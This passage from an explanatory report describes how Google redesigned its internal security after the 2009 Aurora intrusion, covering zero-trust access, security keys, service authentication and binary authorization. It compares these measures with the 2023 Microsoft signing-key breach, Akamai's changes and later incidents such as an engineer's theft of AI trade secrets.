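If the proxy allows a request, it removes the employee's login credential before passing the request on. Cittadini and colleagues explain that this stops an application from sending the same credential back through the proxy. An intruder who has taken over one internal application therefore can't collect its visitors' logins and use them on other applications. The proxy and the application also authenticate each other, so the application can verify that a request has been through the checks. The proxy logs each request with the user and the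 device, which gives investigators one place to look after a break-in.

Central rules are also quick to change. When Google learned of a zero-day vulnerability in plugins that came with Chrome, it wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

Google built an unprivileged network for its offices so that laptops there could not bypass the proxy and connect straight to the servers. A laptop on this network can reach the internet, a few basic services such as address lookup, and the systems that configure Google's computers. A strict filter separates the network from the rest of Google's network. When someone plugs in a laptop or joins the office Wi-Fi, the laptop presents its certificate, and a server assigns it to the unprivileged network. Devices that Google doesn't recognise go to a guest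 network or to one that offers only help with repairs.

### An engineer in a café

Ward follows a request for a code-review tool through the whole system. The example below applies the same steps to Google's bug tracker. The paper suggests a stricter rule for the tracker, under which only full-time engineers may use it, and only on engineering devices. Suppose an engineer sits down in a café with a fully updated laptop.

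1. She joins the café's Wi-Fi. It first shows a login page, which prevents her laptop from fetching Google's connection settings. A browser extension recognises this common problem, described by Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *BeyondCorp 5*. It prompts her to switch it to a direct connection until she has got past the login page.
2. She enters the bug tracker's address, which leads to the access proxy. Her laptop presents its certificate.
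3. The proxy has no token for her yet, so it sends her to single sign-on. She gives her password and second proof of identity, receives a token and returns to the proxy.
4. The access control engine checks that she belongs to the group of full-time engineers. It also checks a trust level for her as a user, which can change if, for example, she connects from somewhere new.
5. The engine checks that the laptop is a managed engineering device in good standing, and that its trust tier is high enough for the bug tracker.
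6. The proxy forwards her request, and the bug tracker opens.

The engine repeats steps 4 and 5 for each request she makes, but she doesn't have to log in again until her token expires. It can also set different conditions for different functions, such as stricter ones for changing a bug report than for reading it. If she were in the office, the only difference would be the extra check when her laptop joined the network.

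The next day she brings another laptop, which has missed a security update. Its certificate is valid and her password is correct, so everything goes as before until step 5. If the update was minor, the laptop may have dropped to a middle tier, where it can open only some applications. If the update was critical, the laptop may reach only the services that help repair it, and she can't open the bug tracker.

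A button on the error page takes her to a portal where she can read, in plain language, why she was refused and what to do. She installs the update, the inventory records it, and the trust inferer raises the laptop's tier. Once the change reaches the proxy, usually in under a second, she can open the bug tracker. It can take several minutes if the inventory has to poll the source of the information.

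The VPN gateways that checked whether a laptop was up to date in 2009 did so only when it connected. BeyondCorp keeps checking after the laptop has connected, and it can require more for some applications than for others.

A list of what an application requires would help an intruder as much as an employee, so Google's portal explains less to less trusted users and devices, and sometimes only tells people to contact the help desk. Escobedo and colleagues put the number of refusals at about 12 million a day for web traffic alone. That is dozens per device for a company with several hundred thousand devices, so most refusals probably went to programs making automatic requests or to strangers on the internet rather than to employees.

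### The Aurora attack against the new design

The table lists the seven steps that Stamos found across the victims of the 2009 attacks and shows how each would apply to a network that has moved completely to BeyondCorp. The right-hand column is an inference from Google's papers, which do not make this comparison.

| Step in 2009 | With BeyondCorp |
| --- | --- |
| 1. An employee opens a malicious website | Not blocked |
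| 2. A browser flaw installs malware | Not blocked if the flaw is new, though fewer employees have old browsers |
| 3. The malware calls its control server | Not blocked, because laptops can reach the internet |
| 4. The intruder uses administrator credentials to gain more power on the network | Much harder, because laptops cannot connect directly to most servers |
| 5. The intruder copies the central password database | Much harder from an ordinary laptop, but possible from the computer of someone who administers it |
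| 6. The intruder returns through the VPN with a cracked password or an invented user | Blocked in most cases |
| 7. The intruder takes source code or other valuable data | Blocked unless the intruder controls the computer of someone with access |

The clearest gain is at step 6. An intruder who tries an employee's cracked password from a computer in another country lacks both the second proof of identity and a device in Google's inventory. An invented user would need an entry in the database of users and groups. To get back in, the intruder would normally need to control one of Google's own machines.

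The first three steps of the attack would have worked almost as well under BeyondCorp, because it controls access to internal applications and the malicious page was on the public internet. The Internet Explorer flaw was a zero-day, so a fully updated laptop with that browser could have been in the highest tier when the malware arrived. BeyondCorp would have helped more once Google understood the flaw, because Google could then have blocked every vulnerable browser with one rule, as it later did with the Chrome plugins.

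Malware on a laptop that appears healthy can do whatever the laptop's user is allowed to do. It can send requests from the laptop itself, with a genuine certificate and token, so it doesn't need to copy the private key out of the security chip. The access control engine would approve the requests because they appear to come from an authorised employee on a trusted machine. The proxy would log them, and an unusual number might reveal the intruder, but only if somebody noticed.

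The intruders' route from China to the Gaia developers' computers isn't public, so nobody outside Google can tell whether BeyondCorp would have stopped them. If they connected from machine to machine with stolen administrator credentials, BeyondCorp would probably have made their work much harder. But Ward describes a filter between the unprivileged network and the rest of Google, which leaves open whether two laptops on that network could still reach each other.

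The intruders might also have reached the source code without any such connection. An employee in Beijing could presumably look up colleagues in the staff directory under either design. An intruder using that employee's account could have found the Gaia developers and sent one of them the same malicious link, this time from a colleague. If the developer clicked on it, the intruder would have gained a machine with legitimate access to the source code. This route is slower and leaves more traces, but every check in the café example would pass.

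BeyondCorp limits what an intruder could do with the stolen Gaia code. If the intruder used a flaw in the code to forge an employee's login token, the proxy would still require a trusted device. Google's customers don't get this protection, because they read their Gmail on their own computers, which are not in Google's inventory.

The design also creates some very attractive targets. Anyone who could change the inventory or the access rules could let themselves in, and anyone who controlled the systems that configure laptops could install software on them. If an intruder has compromised several laptops and the server that configures them, Perry and colleagues advise dealing with the server first, because it could otherwise pass the intruder's changes on to the rebuilt laptops.

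### Moving a working company

Google ran the old and new networks side by side for years while employees moved across in groups. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of the move.

Google first considered closing off the old network one application or server at a time. This would have been hard to coordinate, and each closure could have stopped people from doing their jobs. Google decided instead to set up the unprivileged network in its final form and move computers onto it as they became ready. People could move before every application was ready, and those who still needed the old network could keep using it.

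Google set up a new network next to the old one, as an AI developer might, but moved the same people, laptops and applications onto it. A laptop qualified to move if its owner could keep working on the new network. The trust inferer took antivirus reports and missing updates into account, but Google was not using the move to search for malware. An intruder who already controlled a well-maintained laptop could have moved across with it.

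Google first had to give every laptop and desktop a certificate and change the settings on every office switch, so that a central server could assign each device to a network. Peck and colleagues report that this work alone took years, and that several more years passed before the server could use the trust tiers. At first the server copied the existing assignments. Google ran it in an auditing mode, compared its assignments with the old ones, and let it control network access only when there were few differences. The first access rules for applications were just as cautious, and reproduced the old perimeter.

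Applications moved in three stages, which Ward sets out:

1. Employees in the office open the application directly, and everyone else uses the VPN.
2. Employees on the old office network still open it directly, while those on the new network or outside the office go through the access proxy.
3. Everyone goes through the access proxy.

The second stage let two colleagues use the same application on the same day, one in the old way and one in the new.

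To decide who should move to the new network first, Google compared the applications that jobs across the company required with those that were ready. It then picked groups from finance, sales, legal and engineering. It also recorded a sample of the traffic on its existing network and compared it with the new network's rules to find programs that would stop working after the move. It unexpectedly found some unauthorised traffic, as well as services that had supposedly been shut down but were still running for no clear reason.

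Samples could miss something that an employee did once a month, so Google also installed a simulator on employees' computers. The simulator applied the new network's rules to everything the computer sent while it was still on the old network. Ward gives the conditions for moving:

- For 30 days the simulator only kept a log. Google looked for computers on which more than 99.9% of the traffic complied with the new rules.
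- If the figure was above 99.99%, the simulator began to block the traffic that didn't comply. An employee who ran into trouble could switch it back to logging.
- After 30 successful days of blocking, Google marked the computer as ready, and it joined the new network the next time it connected.

Switching off the simulator on one laptop took moments and was much easier than changing the network. Once the web applications were behind the proxy, this automatic process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year.

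Google had an advantage here that many companies lack, because it already preferred applications that run in a browser. Other applications took more work. Some employees kept their files on shared servers whose protocol lacked the encryption and authentication that Google wanted, so Google moved home directories to the employees' own disks, with automatic backups, and most other shared files to Google Drive. Computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on the file servers that they needed special solutions. For third-party software that expected a direct connection, Google built encrypted tunnels, which the proxy opened only after the usual checks of the user and device.

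The weakness of this careful approach was that new computers stayed on the old network until the simulator had analyzed them, and employees who hadn't moved could keep adopting programs that wouldn't work on the new one. After fixing the most common problems, Google went from site to site and put everyone on the new network by default, except for people whose jobs depended on applications that weren't ready.

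Exceptions kept the business running during the migration. Employees could ask for a temporary exemption if they needed a particular application. Osborn and colleagues write that Google gave each exception for a service an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced, so that the pressure fell on the people who ran the service rather than its users. Exceptions also made it harder to understand the system and to tell why it had refused someone.

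Many exceptions nonetheless lasted far longer than Google had expected. After the first wave of moves succeeded, management support faded and work on the remaining applications was underfunded. The number of employees who still depended on exceptions grew, in groups that ranged from dozens of people to thousands. Their needs were the hardest to meet, so the share of computers that had moved makes Google look closer to finishing than it was.

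Bad data caused a different kind of trouble. In most companies a wrong serial number in a list of equipment is a minor annoyance, but here it could lock an employee out. Google audited its whole fleet before introducing BeyondCorp, and still ran into problems:

- People mistyped or swapped identifiers when they recorded new equipment, and sometimes the number on a label differed from the one stored in the machine.
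- Repairs moved parts between computers, so that one record could describe two machines.
- Serial numbers that should have been unique occasionally appeared twice, especially on virtual desktops, where the user could choose the number.

Osborn and colleagues warn that errors in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. Google replaced typing with barcode scanners where it could, and stopped technicians from installing an operating system on a new machine until its record was correct. It also ran made-up devices through the system to check that each was assigned the right trust tier. Better records also helped Google get security updates onto more of its computers.

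A failure of BeyondCorp itself could have been much worse, because it might also have locked out the staff who had to repair it. Google let a very small group of maintainers restore the inventory to an earlier state, and built repair routes that did not depend on the access proxy. These routes are necessary, but they would also be useful to an intruder.

Google moved its staff in stages. The pilot began close to the project team and spread first to offices with trained technicians, and the most critical work moved last. Employees received an email with a timeline beforehand, and those with an urgent deadline could postpone the move on a website. Google also used office hours, posters and laptop stickers to help staff. Anyone whose laptop was lost or at home could borrow a Chromebook from a self-service station for up to five days and be working again within minutes. These loans would presumably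 also help employees whose laptops the security team took away as suspect.

Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp accounted for 0.8% of the help desk's issues at first and 0.3% by 2017. It caused 30% fewer support issues than comparable changes to Google's internal technology. They roughly estimate that the time employees saved by not using the VPN was worth more than the project cost. These figures are good evidence that a large company can make such a change without halting its work. They measure disruption, though, not how many intruders the new system kept out.

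Google phased out the VPN gradually. New employees kept requesting access out of habit, even though BeyondCorp already worked on their laptops, until Google began explaining the system at orientation. Google used software to track which services existing VPN users opened. Anyone who went 45 days without opening one that required the VPN got an email saying their access would expire in 30 days, and a reminder a week before it did. In late 2017, Escobedo and colleagues still described shutting down the VPN entirely as a future step.

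## What did Google change in logins, data centres and software releases?

BeyondCorp controls how employees reach internal applications. Much of what an intruder would want at Google is on the data-centre servers that run services such as Gmail and the login system Gaia. An AI developer's model weights are usually stored on similar servers. Google protects its servers with other controls on how people log in, how programs communicate and what software may run.

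### Why a fake login page gains nothing

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that proves to a website that the key's owner is present. At Google it replaced one-time codes, the short numbers that a phone or gadget produces for a single login. Those codes stop an intruder who has only cracked a password, but an intruder who runs a convincing fake login page can get around them. The employee types the password and the code into the fake page, and the intruder enters both on the real page before the code expires.

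Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, a Google paper from 2016, assumed that most users would fall for such a page, especially if its address looked nearly right. Their design therefore leaves it to the browser and the device to compare addresses. When an employee registers a security key with a site, the device creates a private key, which only it can use, and a public key, which the site stores. The site can check a signature with the public key but can't produce one. A login then works as follows:

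1. The employee enters her password. The site sends her browser a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and a label that identifies her key pair.
2. The browser adds the address of the page she is on and passes everything to the device. The page has no say in which address the browser reports.
3. The device checks that it created this key pair for this address. If it did, it waits for her to touch it.
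4. The device signs its answer, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

In an example from slides by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised the design, such a signature confirms that a user is present, that the challenge was 337423, and that the address was accounts.google.com.

If she is on a fake page, the intruder can send her password to the real site, receive a genuine challenge and pass it to her browser. But the browser gives the device the fake page's address, and the device won't sign because it created the key pair for a different address. If the fake page asks the device for a new key pair instead, the resulting signatures won't match the key registered to her Google account. An old signature won't work either, because the challenge changes every time.

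In an Aurora-style attack, security keys hinder the sixth step in Stamos's pattern, in which the intruder logs in from outside with a cracked password. They would not have prevented the first infection, since the malicious page didn't ask for a password. They also don't stop an intruder from presenting stolen password hashes to other Windows computers, because no website is involved. Malware on the employee's computer can still use a session she has already opened. A site checks the security key before it issues a login cookie, so an intruder who learned from Gaia's code how to forge cookies would bypass the check.

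Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, and Lang and colleagues studied two years of the rollout. In a two-day sample, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, and none with security keys did. Logging in with keys was also much faster, even though most staff had previously used a USB device that typed the code for them. Codes led to more support requests than keys throughout the transition, and Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Google spent more on hardware, because it bought a key for each computer, or about two per employee.

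This is good evidence that security keys are practical for a large company. A small reservation is that a two-day sample favours people who log in often and have had the most practice. The evidence doesn't show whether the keys reduced break-ins. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that the security benefit is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. Employees also used codes from a phone app until 2017, according to Krebs on Security (2018). By 2024, when Google updated its security overview, security keys were mandatory for staff.

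### Programs that prove their identity

In December 2019, Google announced BeyondProd, a security model for the servers that run its products (Google, 2019). Google argued, as ITOps Times reported, that firewalls can't fully protect data centres, just as they can't fully protect office networks. Google still filters traffic at the edge of its network, partly to absorb floods of hostile requests, but it doesn't trust a program just because it runs inside the network.

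A product like Gmail depends on many separate programs spread over thousands of machines. Each has an identity of its own and a certificate to prove it. Google last updated its description of BeyondProd in May 2024, and its security overview gives the example of a Gmail user whose address book is in another service, Contacts:

1. The user's request reaches the servers at the edge of Google's network, which pass it to Gmail.
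2. Gmail sends the user's login credential to a central identity service and receives a ticket for that user, valid only briefly.
3. Gmail asks Contacts for the address book and forwards the ticket. The two programs check each other's certificates and encrypt the exchange.
4. Contacts confirms that the caller is Gmail, that Gmail may make this kind of request, and that the ticket covers the user whose data it wants.

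With the ticket, an intruder who took over part of Gmail would have to wait for users to open Gmail before requesting their contacts, instead of requesting anybody's at any time.

The certificates and encryption come from a system called Application Layer Transport Security, or ALTS. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) explains that developers run test versions of a service under a different identity, which the live services can refuse to trust. An attacker who controls a developer's test server therefore does not necessarily gain access to live data. Google replaced running programs' certificates about every two days and people's certificates after 20 hours.

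Certificates for production machines often have no expiry date, so Google needs another way to cancel one that an intruder has copied. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in Google's 2020 book, describes a list of revoked certificates that Google can update in an emergency if it suspects that someone has obtained the underlying keys. Few companies in 2009 could have cut off an intruder's access to all their servers so quickly.

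BeyondProd makes moving between servers harder, because an intruder who controls a program can make only the requests that program is allowed to make. But somebody has to administer the servers, and an intruder could use an administrator's account to get around this restriction.

### A second person for sensitive commands

Google's staff used to manage servers through SSH, a tool for running commands on a remote machine. Anyone with the right credentials could run almost any command, including ones that copied other credentials or installed a backdoor. By June 2024, Google had removed this access for most employees. They now work through intermediary programs that accept a limited set of commands, and a second authorised person must approve the risky ones.

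People who need broader permissions request them and give a reason, and the permissions usually expire within a day. For the most critical services, even emergency access requires a colleague's approval. Google also runs those services on dedicated machines, so an intruder can't reach them by first breaking into a less important program on the same computer.

The one exception is when the approval system fails. Staff can then log in alone with SSH keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records everything they type.

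The equivalent in the 2009 attacks was the domain administrator's account. Under Google's current rules, an intruder with one administrator's account would usually still need a second person's approval. But these rules govern production, and the intruders took Gaia's code from a repository that developers used every day.

### A back door in the login program

Google's main protection against a back door like the one people feared in Gaia is now Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization checks where each program came from before Borg runs it. The May 2024 version of Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the path from source code to a running service.

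Suppose an intruder controls the computer of one login developer and wants the program to accept a secret password. Under the default rules for a service that handles sensitive data, these are the intruder's options:

- **Submit the change in the developer's name.** Another engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the code.
- **Build an altered program on the developer's computer.** Borg rejects it. Only Google's central build system can produce the required certificate, which records the source code that went into the program.
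- **Alter the program after the build.** The certificate contains a hash of the finished file, so the two no longer match.
- **Leave the program alone and change its settings.** Settings go through the same review as code.
- **Use the emergency override.** This works, but the developer must give a reason, and Google's central security team and the owners of the service both receive a notification.

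Borg runs the check before it gives a program the certificate that proves its identity to other services. An unauthorised copy of the login program would therefore have trouble getting data from those services, even if the intruder found somewhere to run it. Google also rechecks running programs at least once a day and keeps the source code for at least 18 months. Investigators could use those records to review an intrusion that lasted a year, as officials alleged in Google's case.

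The weakest point is probably the human reviewer. A skilled intruder can disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake, and a busy colleague may approve it. The Aurora intruders also reached the computers of several Gaia developers. If they had controlled two colleagues' machines, they might have written a change on one and approved it on the other. Google also admits that it often can't apply the same review to every change outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

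Binary Authorization doesn't prevent theft, because an intruder can copy code without running anything in a data centre. Google says that human review before each run is impractical when developing machine-learning code iteratively, and that it uses other controls there. An AI developer that wanted to copy the system would face this problem in much of its research.

At first, Google let teams run the checks without blocking anything, so they could find and fix violations. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) is the most recent account, from November 2025, when Borg was launching more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. It reports that the cautious start left operations staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost from the beginning, while existing ones still need cleaning up.

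### Servers that check their own boot code

A computer runs several layers of software before any ordinary program starts. The first is firmware, which is stored on the circuit board. Malware in firmware can remain after someone replaces the hard drive and reinstalls the operating system.

Google checks the software on its servers with Titan, a security chip it designed. According to Google's May 2024 explanation, Titan hashes the firmware before it runs, the firmware does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the operating system. The machine's credentials are encrypted on its disk, and Titan unlocks them only if the hashes match the software Google intended for that machine. A server with altered firmware may still switch on, but it can't identify itself to other servers, so it receives no work or user data until an automatic system repairs it.

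When Google fixes a flaw in a server's firmware or operating system, it issues new credentials that only the corrected version can unlock, and revokes the old ones. If an intruder reinstalls the vulnerable version, the server can't unlock the new credentials and so can't stay in use.

None of Stamos's seven steps involved firmware, and nobody has reported that the Aurora intruders altered any. Boot checks obstruct a possible later stage of an attack, when an intruder tries to survive a cleanup. They are less useful against malware that arrives while a server is running, at least until the server restarts. Google also takes seriously the risk that someone with physical access could intercept the credentials between Titan and the processor. Its newer hardware, which Google described in September 2024, adds a second checking component, Caliptra, inside the processor's package.

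The design has since reached laptops, where the 2009 attacks began. The Machine Herald's *OpenTitan Becomes the First Open-Source Silicon Root of Trust to Ship* (2026) reported in March that Dell Chromebooks now contained OpenTitan, an open-source chip from a project Google helped launch. Google planned to put it in data centres later that year.

### The links between data centres

Google keeps copies of emails and other user data in several data centres, which exchange them over private fibre-optic lines. In October 2013 the Washington Post revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic on such lines at Google and Yahoo. Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* reproduces part of the article. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought the companies had probably left the data unencrypted because they considered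 private lines secure. If so, they trusted those lines in the same way that companies relying on perimeter security trust their office networks.

Google approved encryption between its data centres in 2012 and sped up the work in June 2013, after the first disclosures about NSA surveillance, according to The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013). By March 2014 it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between the data centres. Lidzborski (2014), in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability*, called this a top priority since "last summer's revelations".

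Encrypting traffic between data centres protects it from cable taps, which no public account of Aurora mentions. The closest connection to the 2009 attacks is McAfee's finding that Perforce sent passwords across the network unencrypted, where an intruder could have read them. Encrypting internal traffic prevents this. According to its 2024 overview, Google now automatically encrypts traffic between its data centres. It exempts some high-performance work, but only where the traffic stays within a data centre's physical security.

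### Which changes came from Aurora?

Google has tied only some of these changes to the attack. The clearest case is security keys, because Google's 2020 book lists their spread among the changes that followed Aurora. But Lang and colleagues gave phishing and a series of recent account takeovers as their reasons for the keys.

ALTS can't have been a response to Aurora, because Google began developing it in 2007. Traffic between Google's data centres was still open to eavesdroppers six years later, so the existence of a security system is little evidence of how much it protects. The NSA disclosures explain why Google hurried to encrypt those links, but not why it approved the project in 2012. Aurora may have contributed to that decision, though Google has not said so.

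Lees and Chuvakin trace Binary Authorization to the growth of Borg and the limits of perimeter security. Google's paper presents it as a defence against insiders, but its definition of insiders includes outsiders using an employee's stolen credentials, which fits the Aurora intruders well. Aurora therefore plausibly had some influence on Binary Authorization. Google cited the rise in attacks on the lowest layers of software as a reason for Titan.

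Google would probably have built much of this without Aurora. The company also started from an unusually good position, because most of its teams already shared one code repository, one build system and a habit of reviewing each other's work. Another company without these would have to create them before it could enforce anything like Binary Authorization.

Google says Aurora led it to create new specialised teams. Its 2022 film series profiles several of its security teams, including the Threat Analysis Group and Project Zero. The Threat Analysis Group tracks attackers and their methods, and shares its findings outside Google. Project Zero looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, the kind of flaw the intruders used to enter the first computer in China.

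## Did the redesign make Google harder to break into?

The redesign probably made Google harder to break into, at least for an intruder who tries to log in from outside with a stolen password. But most of the evidence comes from Google, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of break-ins at similar companies with and without such a redesign.

Comparing Google before and after Aurora gives only weak evidence of whether the redesign worked. The company introduced BeyondCorp, security keys and its data-centre controls over many of the same years, while also spending and hiring heavily. If break-ins became rarer, any of these could be the reason. Google has not published a count of intrusions for either period. Even if it did, the two counts would be hard to compare, because a company that logs every request will find intrusions it would once have missed.

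Official zero-trust programmes provide little evidence either, since they mostly measure adoption. The US military's target level, for example, measures how much an organisation has put in place but not how well it resists an attack. A more useful test would be to send the same red team into an organisation before and after a redesign and record how far it got each time.

### Phishing after security keys

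Google's most specific claim, made in July 2018, is that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (2018). Naked Security's *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* quotes the spokesperson's slightly more guarded statement that Google had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it introduced the keys.

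The claim is believable. Attackers must have tried many times in a year and a half, and they would fail because a security key does not sign for a fake web address. The size of the change is harder to judge because Google gave no figure for earlier years. Many employees already had keys by 2016, so takeovers may have been rare before Google made the keys compulsory. The claim also doesn't cover takeovers that nobody noticed.

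The record is good evidence for security keys, and hardly any evidence about the rest of the redesign.

### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

The closest thing to a comparison is an intrusion at Microsoft in May and June 2023. The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals through Exchange Online, the email service Microsoft runs for its customers. They got into the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google found a link between Storm-0558 and the Aurora group, so some of the same people may have attacked the login systems of both companies, 14 years apart.

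The Cyber Safety Review Board explained how the intruders were able to read other people's mail. When someone signs in, Microsoft's login service issues a token and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox if it is valid. In 2023 the mail service did not check whether the login service had issued the token. Anyone with the private key could therefore write a token in another person's name, sign it and read that person's mail without a password.

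The intruders had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for its consumer accounts infrequently and by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. The 2016 key still worked in 2023, and Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn its staff about old keys.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But customers had asked for one place to look up Microsoft's consumer and business keys, and Microsoft provided it without properly updating the software that had to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, Exchange Online accepted a token for a government mailbox that was signed with a consumer key. Together, the two mistakes let the intruders open essentially any Exchange Online account.

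State Department analysts, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They noticed unusual access to mailboxes in mid-June through an alert they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, so most victims could not have written a similar one. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to realise that the intruders were making their own tokens.

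Microsoft's investigators then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post describing the most probable one, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence of a crash file containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024. By the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had stolen the key. The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought, but no direct evidence connects the two intrusions.

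### What other cloud providers did differently

The Board found that the other large cloud providers had responded to Aurora by protecting their login systems better, each in its own way.

Google now gives a unique identifier to as many of its tokens as possible and records it in a database when it issues the token. A token that an intruder forged with a stolen key would carry a valid signature but have no entry in the database, so Google could reject it. This removes much of the danger that the theft of Gaia's code created. Google also shortened the time that tokens without a database record stay valid, and it replaces its keys automatically where it can.

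Amazon's cloud business gives each customer separate keys for each user or role. Every request carries a signature that authorises only that action, so an intruder who intercepts the request can't use it for anything else. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys for signing requests. With either design, stealing one customer's key should not expose all the others.

The Board said each of the practices it recommended would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion at Microsoft. It noted that the database check can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login.

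Almost none of this involves BeyondCorp, which doesn't cover customers' accounts. The Board listed Google's zero-trust networks and security keys among the measures that protect its login system. These measures may well make a signing key harder to steal, but we can't tell whether they would have prevented the theft of Microsoft's key, because nobody knows how the intruders stole it. The comparison mostly supports Google's changes to its tokens and keys.

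### Why the Microsoft case proves little about Google

A spy agency that wanted the State Department's email had to break into Microsoft, which hosted it, so the intruders would have had good reason to attack Microsoft even if Google had been the easier target. It is also unclear whether they tried Google in those years. Microsoft missed the forged tokens until a customer reported them. Other companies could have missed a similar attack, so the lack of a known case elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems.

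The Board also knew much more about Microsoft than about Google, Amazon and Oracle. It questioned Microsoft for months about one intrusion, but relied on briefings from the other three companies to describe their controls.

Microsoft had a second serious breach soon afterwards, by a group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence. The company disclosed in January 2024 that the group had got into its corporate email, and in March that it had also reached some source code and internal systems. This second breach strengthens the Board's judgement that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", but it is not evidence that Google's was good.

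Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’*, writes that Microsoft went back to business as usual once it had shut out Storm-0558 and, unlike Google after Aurora, did not reconsider the security of its cloud as a whole. However, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who was a member of the Board, credits Microsoft with significant efforts to improve its foundations and deal with outdated technology.

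Google also has a commercial interest in the comparison because its email and office software competes with Microsoft's. In May 2024, two Google managers responded to the Board's findings in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* (Manfra and Snyder, 2024). They wrote that Aurora had led Google to redesign its internal infrastructure, and that Google had given the Board previously undisclosed details of the attack. They advised governments not to buy their operating systems, email, office software and security tools from the same vendor. The post ended with an offer of favourable prices for US public bodies that switched to Google Workspace.

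They also described the intruders of 2009 and 2023 as the same group, whereas the Board reported only a link to "at least one entity". Google's interest does little to weaken the Board's criticism of Microsoft, which rests largely on what Microsoft itself told the Board, but it is a better reason to be careful with the favourable account of Google's own controls.

### Akamai's nine years

Akamai, which delivers web content for other businesses, was another victim of Aurora. Nine years later, its security chief wrote in *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019) that the attackers had compromised a domain administrator's account, which let them enter any system they wanted. They reached the system they were after, but the data they were looking for did not exist, which Ellis called lucky.

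At least one named victim therefore fits Stamos's pattern at a step where nothing is public about Google.

Akamai first replaced administrator accounts that could log in to everything with accounts limited to particular tasks, and kept these separate from the accounts administrators used for ordinary work. An intruder would then need several mistakes, rather than one, to take over the company. Over the following years Akamai moved from passwords to digital certificates, and later to login requests that employees approve on a device. By 2019, being on the company network no longer gave anyone access to its applications, and Akamai was still making changes.

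Akamai had taken a major step by introducing 802.1X, a standard under which a device must identify itself before it can join an office network. Ellis called it "the wrong path" and expected to discard most of the work within a few years, after which Akamai's offices would only supply an internet connection. This makes sense once the applications check every request themselves, because joining the office network then gives an intruder little advantage.

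Google's offices use the same kind of check to assign laptops to networks, and preparing for it took years. A company starting now might save much of that time by trusting its office networks no more than a café's from the beginning. But Ellis added that Akamai had learned a lot from 802.1X and would have been worse off without it. 802.1X may be more useful during a migration, when the old network still gives access to internal systems and a company has to control who joins it.

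Akamai, a second victim, arrived at a design much like Google's, which shows that a smaller company could build one. Its experience doesn't show how well the design works. Ellis gave no figures for break-ins, and his claim that an intruder can now reach only what the compromised employee can reach describes how the system is meant to work.

### Later incidents at Google

Google's incidents since the redesign show where attackers and thieves can still succeed. Three of them differ in how much zero trust was supposed to help.

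The redesign was never meant to prevent the kind of first infection that North Korean attackers attempted in 2021. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, reported that a group backed by the North Korean government had spent several months approaching vulnerability researchers at several companies and organisations. The attackers first built credibility with them. Google employs such researchers, and its incident responders look back on the operation in the 2022 film series, according to Chronicle, Google's security-operations business. This suggests the attackers targeted Google's staff too, though it is weak evidence of how far they got.

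Limiting what an intruder can reach from an infected laptop may not be enough in this line of work, because the laptop could already hold details of an unfixed vulnerability.

Zero trust should have been some help against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reported that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and, according to prosecutors, uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including the design of Google's own chips. Prosecutors said the thefts began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to train large AI models, according to Business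 Today (2026).

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or known that they would. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret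 theft*).

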